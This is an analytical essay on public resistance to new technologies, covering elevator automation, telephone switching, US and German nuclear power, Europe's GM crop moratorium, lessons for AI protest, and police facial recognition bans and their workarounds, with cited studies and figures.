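*Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) describes in detail the strike that began on September 24, 1945, when 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers walked out. The strike kept more than 1.5 million people from their jobs and cost the economy an estimated $100 million, which Henn mistakenly gives as lost taxes. The dispute was over a contract that a War Labor Board panel had recommended. Automatic elevators were not at issue, because hardly any offices had them.

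Henn quotes no building owner who turned to automatic elevators because of the strike. Automatic elevators would not have kept the city open either, because a quarter of a million garment workers stayed out to respect picket lines and would have done so whatever kind of elevator their buildings had. The settlement also weakens the claim that the strike led owners to automate. An arbitrator gave the strikers favorable terms, and the union's own history, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, says that the strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement. Owners therefore had less reason to fear another strike in the years when automatic elevators became practical. The strike may still have encouraged manufacturers to develop automatic elevators, but the only evidence for this is that the development came after the strike.

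Wages are a much better documented motive. In 1927 Otis estimated that running two elevators around the clock took four operators, at a total cost of about $4,000 a year. Unions then made operators more expensive. A founder of the New York local recalls in *Oral History Interview with Thomas Young* (Weinlein and Thomas, 1977) that its first contract, after a strike in 1934, raised weekly pay from $14–18 in most buildings to $20–24. When the Empire State Building's management decided to convert in 1963, it expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, a saving of roughly $6,000 a year per operator.

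A union that raises wages gives owners a reason to automate, but it can also try to stop them. There is little sign that this union tried. Its president told reporters in 1963 that the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" within a decade, which suggests he did not think the union could block automation.

Building codes could also have held back automatic elevators, though the evidence for this is weak. One local code, in the online collection eCode360, requires a competent operator in every passenger elevator except fully automatic push-button ones. *Section 27-982* of the New York City Administrative Code requires emergency signal equipment in elevators that run without an operator. These rules set conditions for automatic elevators without forbidding them, but they don't show what owners could legally install in the 1920s or 1940s.

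### How frightened riders were

The best evidence of distrust is a 1954 *New Yorker* article, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, which reported that the public "remains leery" of self-service elevators. Most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, the magazine explained, but owners would have operators run them until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. Riders' distrust therefore caused a delay, since owners were paying operators to run elevators that already worked without them. The length of the delay is unclear, but it can hardly have begun before 1950, and most of New York's operators had gone by 1963, so in a typical building it was probably a matter of years.

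The evidence for earlier decades is much weaker. Gray told Henn about passengers who walked in and straight back out, but the broadcast gives no date, place or source. Some of Gray's writing about the 1920s points the other way. Owners of busy buildings could buy a "dual control" elevator, which an operator ran during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran themselves when traffic was light. Difficulty handling crowds would explain this arrangement better than fear would, because the operator was absent when a nervous passenger was most likely to be alone.

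Trade writers of the time even presented the lack of an operator as an attraction. In a 1926 article, one promised apartment owners an elevator that "never loafs in the hallways" and never forgets to stop at a floor. This was sales talk, but it suggests that sellers did not expect every tenant to be terrified.

Fear appeared later, in a different form, but it did not stop the conversion to automatic elevators. The 1963 newspaper story describes young women who would not board a car until perhaps half a dozen people were in it. They were afraid of crime, because there was no longer an operator to serve as a witness. No police figures showed that crime had risen with automatic elevators, but some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars for the doorman to watch.

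### Voices, phones and stop buttons

Manufacturers tried hard to reassure passengers. Early advertisements showed children pressing buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. In 1954 Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in the National Distillers Building in New York, where a tape recording asked passengers to press a button for their floor or told them to let go of the door. One message began "Be calm". Otis followed in 1955 with "Elevoice". Passengers could also stop the car with a red button and call for help by phone or through a loudspeaker.

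Henn says that these innovations worked, but his only evidence is that operators later disappeared. They would probably have disappeared anyway once the controls were good enough and the savings large enough. To find out whether the voices helped, someone would have had to compare similar elevators with and without them. The National Distillers Building was almost ideal for this, because only one of its ten automatic elevators talked, but nobody seems to have counted how many people preferred the talking one.

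Another problem with the stop button as an explanation is that Otis's operatorless design of 1925 already had a safety switch for stopping the car, yet busy offices kept employing operators for another quarter of a century. The button may still have comforted people, just as participants in the algorithm experiments were more willing to use a forecast when they could adjust it slightly. The New York code shows that emergency signals became a legal requirement as well as a comfort. The voices were partly there to instruct passengers. *Engineering News-Record*, a construction magazine, described Elevoice as a way to eliminate confusion, and passengers can be confused about which button to press without being afraid.

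### Telephone exchanges

In an early telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by hand. Mechanical switching, which inventors had devised by the 1880s, let callers dial the number themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T did not start automating until the late 1910s, and that the whole process, counted from the invention, took nearly a century, which puts its completion in the 1970s. AT&T was the largest company in the United States for most of that time, so it could afford to automate. It also had about as strong a reason to do so as any company could have, because operators had once made up more than half of its workforce.

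Feigenbaum and Gross also studied what happened when the machines arrived. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) reports that AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. Because cities converted at different times, the economists could use individual census records to compare places that had just converted with places that had not. Their earlier summary, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021), reports that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The machines displaced operators quickly once a city had them, but there was a long delay beforehand while AT&T decided whether and where to install them.

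Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the way AT&T's operations depended on one another. Nearly every other activity in the business had developed around the operators, so the company could not simply replace them with machines. Without an operator, for example, a caller needed a dial telephone and a number to look up. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted its organization and the technology to fit each other. Even then, Feigenbaum and Gross found, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the equipment improved or as service areas grew.

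This explanation does not involve public distrust. Some callers presumably disliked having to dial, but once the company converted their exchange, they could refuse only by giving up the telephone. Cost, unlike distrust, also easily explains why large markets came first.

AT&T decided to start using mechanical switching about three decades after its invention, and the last operators' switchboards were gone about half a century later, all without much resistance from the public. A long delay in using a machine's capabilities is therefore not, in itself, evidence that anyone resisted. Evidence of resistance has to be more specific, such as the automatic elevators in 1954 that owners had already paid for but still would not run without an operator.

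## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops met far more organized resistance than automatic elevators did. Opponents sued, marched, tore up fields and won seats in parliaments, and some rich countries adopted much less of each technology than its makers had planned. Public opposition explains more of Europe's rejection of GM crops than of the American nuclear slowdown, where people usually overestimate its effect.

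### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The health effects were tiny. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, cites an official estimate that people within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose from a chest X-ray. In the popular account, the accident turned Americans against nuclear power and ended its growth.

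The order books tell against this. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a US government compilation.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 13 |
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 17 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 87 |
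| 1985–1990 | 0 | 8 | 112 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 |

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cannot have ended a boom in reactor orders, because the boom had ended four years earlier. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. Before the accident, they had already cancelled 53 of the 124 orders they would eventually cancel. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

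The accident could still have prevented a recovery or ended projects under way. The American fleet kept growing for another decade. Fifty-one reactors received full-power licenses between 1980 and 1996, and nuclear output more than doubled between 1978 and 1990. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) nevertheless argue that the accident halted the fleet's growth, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an old goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which the industry was far from meeting, since American utilities had ordered 259 reactors in total.

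### Why utilities stopped ordering

The simplest explanation is that utilities no longer needed the power. According to Koomey's figures, electricity demand grew by about 7% a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. A reactor ordered in 1970 to meet the demand expected in 1980 was therefore likely to be surplus. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or higher through 1984.

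A utility with spare capacity has little reason to finish a reactor quickly, and international evidence supports this link between demand and construction. In *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization*, Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016) compared construction times across countries and found that builders finish reactors faster where they expect stronger economic growth.

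Interest rates also rose sharply, peaking at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. High rates hurt reactors more than most power plants because the owner borrows heavily for years before selling any electricity. For example, a reactor that needs $1 billion in labor and materials, spread evenly over construction and financed at 10%, costs about $1.3 billion with interest if it takes five years to build and about $1.8 billion if it takes eleven. A lawsuit or new safety rule that delays construction therefore adds more to the cost when interest rates are high, and there is no clean way to divide that added cost between the delay and the rates.

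The industry also made its own mistakes. Utilities rushed into larger designs before they had learned much from the smaller ones, and began building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), a group critical of the industry, estimates that electricity customers paid well over $200 billion for cost overruns. It quotes *Forbes* magazine, which in 1985 called the whole episode "the largest managerial disaster in business history".

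Weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, though. It explains why utilities would build fewer plants, but not why they chose coal for the ones they did build. The trade magazine POWER lists competition from coal among nuclear power's problems in the early 1970s, along with financing trouble and state certification. A full explanation also has to cover why reactors became so expensive.

### Cost, delay and regulation

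Reactors that American utilities completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* By the late 1970s, the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months. Costs rose too. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected "overnight" construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Overnight cost excludes interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

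American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs rose much less in the other countries studied, except South Korea, where they fell. Lovering and colleagues conclude that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology, and that the accident had a distinct effect on costs in the United States.

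Some of the gap comes from grouping reactors by when they were finished, since slower projects were more likely to finish after the accident. Of two reactors begun in 1972, one that took six years counts as "before the accident" and one that took nine counts as "after", even if the accident had nothing to do with the difference. Construction costs were also already rising steeply before the accident. The Cato Institute notes that they rose by 190% among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before it. St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, still took only six years to build.

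Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, also argue that it makes no sense to leave out interest for a technology whose main weakness is slow construction. They say that the French figures omit about a third of the true cost, and that the South Korean figures came unaudited from the country's nuclear utility. In almost every other country, costs rose from the 1970s onwards. France, Germany and Britain had no accident like Three Mile Island, so that accident can explain at most part of the increase. These are strong objections to the claim that nuclear power need not get more expensive, but weaker ones to the finding that American costs rose unusually fast.

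The Breakthrough Institute essay, whose author co-wrote the cost study, blames regulation and points to an earlier jump in costs that began with a lawsuit. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court (the essay wrongly says the Supreme Court) that regulators had to review each reactor's environmental effects much more thoroughly. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer on average and cost about 25% more. The essay exaggerates when it says that licensing "ground to a halt for two years". Regulators issued eight construction permits in 1972, twice as many as in 1971. The ruling also didn't deter utilities, which ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973 than in any other two years.

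The engineer Nick Touran (2020) gives a much smaller figure for the direct effect of Three Mile Island. He reports that retrofits raised the capital cost of American plants by about 28% on average, but changes prompted by the accident made up only 12% of that increase, or a little over 3% of the plant's cost. Other regulation accounted for half of the retrofit cost, and the utilities' own improvements for the rest. These figures leave out delay, which probably cost more than the new equipment.

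The most detailed study of rising nuclear construction costs is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). It divides the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The reactor had barely changed, but designing, checking and managing the work around it took far more people.

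The same study also covered the containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to keep radiation in after an accident. Between 1976 and 1987 its design stayed the same, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by about 40% and the amount of concrete by about 50%, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. Productivity in the rest of the construction industry fell much more slowly. On-site inspections and safety checks caused roughly 30% of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Design changes caused about as much, and generally worsening performance on site caused most of the rest. In one survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time, a problem that protesters and regulators are unlikely to have caused.

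The 30% does not measure regulation's whole effect. Some of the redesign was for safety, and constant rule changes may have lowered morale. The containment building was also only 3–4% of the plant's total cost in the years with full data. Still, the missing tools are evidence against the view that regulation alone made American reactors unaffordable.

### How much of it was the public

Opponents brought about some of this regulation, most clearly through the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit. But regulators also learned from accidents, including a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and would have tightened some rules even without a campaign. Koomey thinks some of the stricter regulation after Three Mile Island was plainly justified.

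The public's effect is easiest to see in individual plants. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island was complete, at a cost of roughly $6 billion, when local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. It received a full-power license in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted. Evacuation planning gave public resistance a veto point, even though no technical obstacle remained. Few of the 124 cancelled orders were like this. Utilities abandoned most of the reactors before finishing them, when they had too much capacity and borrowing was expensive.

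Opposition seems to have made American reactors slower to build and more expensive from about 1971, which led to the cancellation of some marginal projects. It probably did not cause the collapse in orders in 1975, since utilities had kept ordering reactors enthusiastically through the first wave of lawsuits and stopped when electricity demand fell. Its effect after 1979 is harder to judge. Distrust of the industry may have discouraged utilities from trying again, but for years they had little need for new reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheap gas and memories of earlier delays, even though the association represents the industry and would have reason to blame protesters.

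The recent growth in electricity demand from AI data centers is a rough test of this reading. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it although its license lasted until 2034. Physics Today links the retirement of American reactors in these years to cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity, among other causes. Despite the site's notoriety, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the reactor's output for 20 years if the owner reopened it. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for a closed reactor in Iowa, and Meta signed agreements in January 2026 covering existing plants and new designs.

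The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* finds that investors have little interest in new large reactors because they consider them too expensive, slow and risky. This obstacle is mostly financial, though past public opposition may have helped create it.

### Closing reactors that already worked

Public resistance contributed much more to Germany's nuclear exit. The Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 legislated a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Huge protests followed in Germany, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and the government reversed itself within months. The last reactors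 closed in April 2023, during an energy crisis brought on by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Germany's reversal ended nuclear generation about a decade earlier than the 2010 extension would have allowed. Measured against the earlier phase-out law, its main effect was to close the oldest reactors a few years early. The movement's larger achievement was that earlier law, which it won through ordinary politics a decade before Fukushima.

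Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing reactors after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running, then compared this with actual output. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The replacement was more dangerous than nuclear power because burning coal puts fine particles into the air people breathe.

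An earlier draft from 2019 put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported that the draft also estimated a 12% rise in local air pollution. Dividing the $8.7 billion cost of the pollution by the 1,100 deaths gives about $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The published version gives a lower estimate, a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

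One objection is that an average is a poor guide to rare catastrophes, and some Germans might knowingly pay a good deal to rule one out. The study cannot settle this question of values. Another objection is that the phase-out was part of a political bargain that also brought large subsidies for wind and solar power. Without the promise to close the reactors, Germany might have built fewer turbines and burned more coal as a result. If so, the estimated cost of the phase-out is too high, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe what the parties would have agreed to without it. The bargain also doesn't explain why Germany closed reactors before coal plants.

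Japan's response to Fukushima was more abrupt. All of its reactors stopped, and utilities replaced them with imported fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that higher prices led people to use less electricity and therefore less heating, which increased deaths during very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

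Their draft states that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident. The accident deaths in this comparison are mostly from the evacuation, since there were no recorded deaths from the accident itself, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. The published paper's abstract omits the comparison but keeps the finding about cold weather. The main doubt is whether the shutdown caused all of the price increase. Oil and gas were expensive in those years, so Japanese electricity would have become somewhat more expensive anyway. The estimate also leaves out air pollution from the replacement fuel, and including it would make the shutdown look worse.

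Both sets of deaths are hard to see. The Fukushima accident was widely known, but German death certificates don't link deaths from air pollution to reactor closures. When the German study first appeared, World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quoted its remark that the public has a "relatively limited" understanding of the harm from local air pollution. Opponents of nuclear power were worried about a real danger, but they seem to have paid much less attention to the danger of the alternative.

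### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

A GM crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, typically so that it resists insects or survives a weedkiller. Environmental groups had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, to little effect, because most Europeans had not heard of the crops. That changed when the first shipments arrived in Europe in 1996. In March of that year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Both events made people suspicious of official assurances and of tampering with animals and food, though neither involved GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

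Campaigners had two main targets, and the first was supermarkets. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 the other major chains had followed. The change cost the chains little because they could buy ordinary soy and maize instead. Their customers lost nothing they valued, since the early GM crops were cheaper or easier to grow but hardly different to a shopper. Europeans were far more accepting of genetic engineering in medicine, which benefited them directly.

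Opponents of GM crops also targeted national governments. New GM crops needed EU approval, which a minority of member states could block. Green parties were in government in France and Germany by 1998, and other countries had already banned crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999 five states said they would hold up any new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed a moratorium.

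Activists also destroyed test plots, sometimes in secret, to make experiments too expensive to run. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The moratorium itself must explain some of that fall, since companies have little reason to test crops they cannot sell.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper scientific basis. The WTO did not consider whether GM crops were safe, and its ruling had very little effect on what European farmers grew. By then the EU had resumed approvals under stricter labeling rules, but governments kept resisting cultivation. In 2015 the EU gave its members the right to ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as agricultural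 policy, and 17 of the 28 then opted out for their whole territory.

So a pause of under six years led to a refusal that has lasted more than 25 years. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, nearly all of it one insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. Lack of interest among farmers does not explain the gap well, because in Spain, where they can plant the maize, it makes up about a third of the country's maize.

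### Where the crops went

Outside Europe, GM crops spread quickly. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, mainly in the Americas and India. The European moratorium probably slowed this somewhat, because exporters worried about losing European buyers, but did not come close to stopping it. Some research also left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF stopped developing GM crops for the European market and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

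Campaigners got GM food off shop shelves in Europe, but European farmers still use GM crops as animal feed. They feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it genetically modified, and shops do not have to label the meat, milk and eggs from these animals as GM-fed.

The harm to health that most shoppers feared from genetically modified (GM) food has not appeared. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe to eat than other foods. Reviews for the European Commission had reached a similar conclusion. The National Academies did identify a serious farming problem, which was that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides used on GM fields, but this was never the main subject of newspaper coverage.

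The EU has since begun to loosen its rules for newer methods. In December 2025 negotiators for its governments and Parliament agreed to treat many gene-edited plants like conventional ones, if the changes to their DNA could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules, so the resistance of the 1990s still restricts the technology it was aimed at, but not every method developed since.

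### Lessons for protest against AI

Supporters of a pause in AI development have studied these campaigns for guidance, and some consider GM crops the best precedent available. The opponents of GM crops won without disasters like Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which helped the opponents of nuclear power. They also won with few protesters. No march against GM food in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, but a few people in superhero costumes could get on the news by occupying a Monsanto office.

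The advice drawn from this is that protest groups should organize before an alarming event occurs, so that they are ready to use it, and should expect that the event may have little to do with the danger they care about. They should present AI as an injustice committed by identifiable companies, because GM campaigners made more progress by vilifying Monsanto as "Monsatan" than anyone is likely to make by citing a probability of extinction. They should also seek allies with their own interests at stake, such as artists whose work AI companies use for training.

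Estimates of how much the protests mattered are much shakier. The protests' effect is the amount by which they raised the chance of the outcome. If Europe had a 60% chance of a GM moratorium without protests and a 75% chance with them, the protests contributed 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 60% from 100% would credit them with 40 points, but this wrongly assumes that they made the moratorium certain. Corrected estimates by a researcher who had joined AI protests attribute 30 to 50 points to protest for the GM moratorium and 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. Both are informed guesses. The GM figure rests on some 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, and the German one on only a few hours' work.

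Critics object that AI has much richer backers than genetically modified crops had. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s, while the companies that pay for AI development are worth trillions. It is also harder now than it was in 2023 to argue that biotechnology firms lobbied more heavily. Those firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. The organizations that lobbied Washington on AI spent $957 million in 2023 alone, although this covers all of their lobbying, not just the part about AI.

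The critics also object that governments regard AI as a source of national power, whereas no government feared that going without GM crops would lose it a war. But governments have sometimes given up technologies that mattered to national power. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s after public opinion shifted, and Germany closed its last reactors when it badly needed electricity. Both governments, however, had reasons to think they could manage without the technology. Sweden's leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would protect them, and Germany could import power from its neighbors.

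Supermarkets also gave GM campaigners an advantage, because they had little stake in GM food and could drop it within a season. An AI company whose main product is AI can't replace it so easily. The campaigners won in Europe, which was nearly enough for people who just didn't want to eat GM food or live near GM crops. A similar regional victory would be worth much less to someone who fears that a dangerous AI system could do harm wherever a company builds it.

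## Police facial recognition

More than 20 American cities and counties have banned their police from using facial recognition, most of them between 2019 and 2021. Campaigners objected to racial bias, wrongful arrests and surveillance, and had good evidence for all three. The bans probably kept police use low in those places, but it continued to grow nationally.

### From a photograph to an arrest

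Police usually start with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. Software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares it with every face in a gallery, often of mugshots or driver's license photos. It then lists either all the faces above a set similarity score or a fixed number of the most similar ones.

American investigators have traditionally used the fixed list, which always contains somebody. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that if the wanted person is not in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong. A human examiner then has to reject them all. If the examiner picks one, police may show a witness that person's photo in a lineup with five "fillers", people they know to be innocent.

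Facial recognition software chooses a suspect for looking like the culprit, so a witness may pick him from a lineup even if he is innocent. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They had 104 students study photos of a man and then look for him in a lineup. In most lineups, the researchers had replaced him with his closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photos. The students wrongly picked the lookalike 8% of the time with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest, where they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler.

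The experiment used only eight suspects, and the students had studied their faces more closely than most crime witnesses can. But real galleries are also much larger. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020 covered 49 million photos and returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

Some arrests involve no witness. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. A bank investigator looking for a fraudster emailed a picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. Maryland detectives compared the photos themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants. Williams spent six months in jail over crimes in a state she had never visited.

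### The bans of 2019 to 2021

San Francisco's 2019 ban was the first, though the city's police said they had already stopped testing the technology. The largest wave of bans followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. Austin passed its ban that June in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds (MacMillan, Washington Post, 2024). Williams's arrest became national news the same month. Boston; Jackson, Mississippi; and Portland, Maine, soon passed bans too.

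In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also banning facial recognition in shops, restaurants and other private businesses open to the public. According to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), Amazon spent $12,000 against the measure, the first time it had lobbied the city. Minneapolis became the 16th city with a police ban in February 2021. By May 2024, a trade group had counted 21 cities or counties with bans, plus the state of Vermont.

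Three large technology companies also pulled back within days of each other in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. None of them was a leading supplier to the police. Specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia kept selling, and IBM later signed a contract with the British Home Office for a system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

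### Repeals and borrowed searches

Some of the bans did not last. Virginia stopped local police from using facial recognition in 2021 but replaced the ban a year later. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the replacement as mainly subjective guidelines that allow broad use. The new law also required the software to score at least 98% in NIST's accuracy tests, which addresses complaints about errors but not about surveillance.

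New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reported in May 2022 that the council was debating a repeal because the ban was seen as hampering officers. In July 2022, the council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. The police then went beyond the new rules by receiving live alerts for about two years from a private camera network that scanned passers-by. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025.

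Police in some cities that kept their bans could ask someone else to run the search. The Markup examined 17 bans and found that in six of the cities, officials said police could still get results from other agencies or from businesses. A Pittsburgh councilman voted for his city's ban under protest, because it exempted software that other police departments share.

MacMillan later documented how this worked. Austin's resolution barred police from using even information obtained from facial recognition, but a detective could email an officer in the suburb of Leander, which had a Clearview account. Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches this way, some of which produced suspects. San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which returned a match. The department admitted that these requests broke the law, but the city did not penalize the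 department. SFist's *SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban by just farming requests out* (2024) concludes that the ban may have been a sham all along.

San Francisco's police probably ran far fewer facial recognition searches under the city's ban than they would have without it, even if they hid most of their requests. *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a Ban the Scan campaign page, puts the New York police department's searches at more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019. At the same rate, a city of San Francisco's size would run hundreds a year. San Francisco's former district attorney suspects that the city's police did hide some requests, by circulating "be on the lookout" fliers that other agencies could run through their own software. The San Francisco police department denies this.

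### The position in 2025 and 2026

Most of the city bans still stand. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition, many of which regulate it without banning it. Syracuse, New York, banned biometric surveillance in March 2026. Members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill in September 2026, after earlier versions failed.

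Police use of facial recognition has grown despite public resistance. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that police in 54 of 268 sampled American cities, or 20%, had the technology by 2020, and estimates that 32% of jurisdictions used it in 2025. The two samples may not be comparable, but one vendor's searches also doubled between 2023 and 2024. City bans do not bind federal immigration agents, who now scan people's faces on the street with a phone app.

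Britain has never banned police facial recognition. Live systems scan everyone who walks past a camera and compare their faces with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in part because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for, but the force later resumed using it under new rules. Police in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and the government has since announced that it will increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. Police also run about 25,000 searches of recorded images a month against 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

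The European Union restricted police facial recognition without banning it entirely. Since February 2025 its AI Act has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing an imminent attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow each of these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve them in advance. Police may still use facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

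The Act also forbids building a face database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, as Clearview did. Such rules can be hard to enforce. Pi and colleagues note that Clearview has not paid fines under Europe's older privacy law, because it has no office there and no assets to seize.

### How biased the software is

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. They found that false positives, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. In one set of good-quality photos, false positive rates were highest for people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men. Rates of missed matches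 varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three.

These error rates are small for any one pair of photos, but a search makes many comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then has up to a 20% chance of a false match (20,000 ÷ 100,000), compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery has four times as many men.

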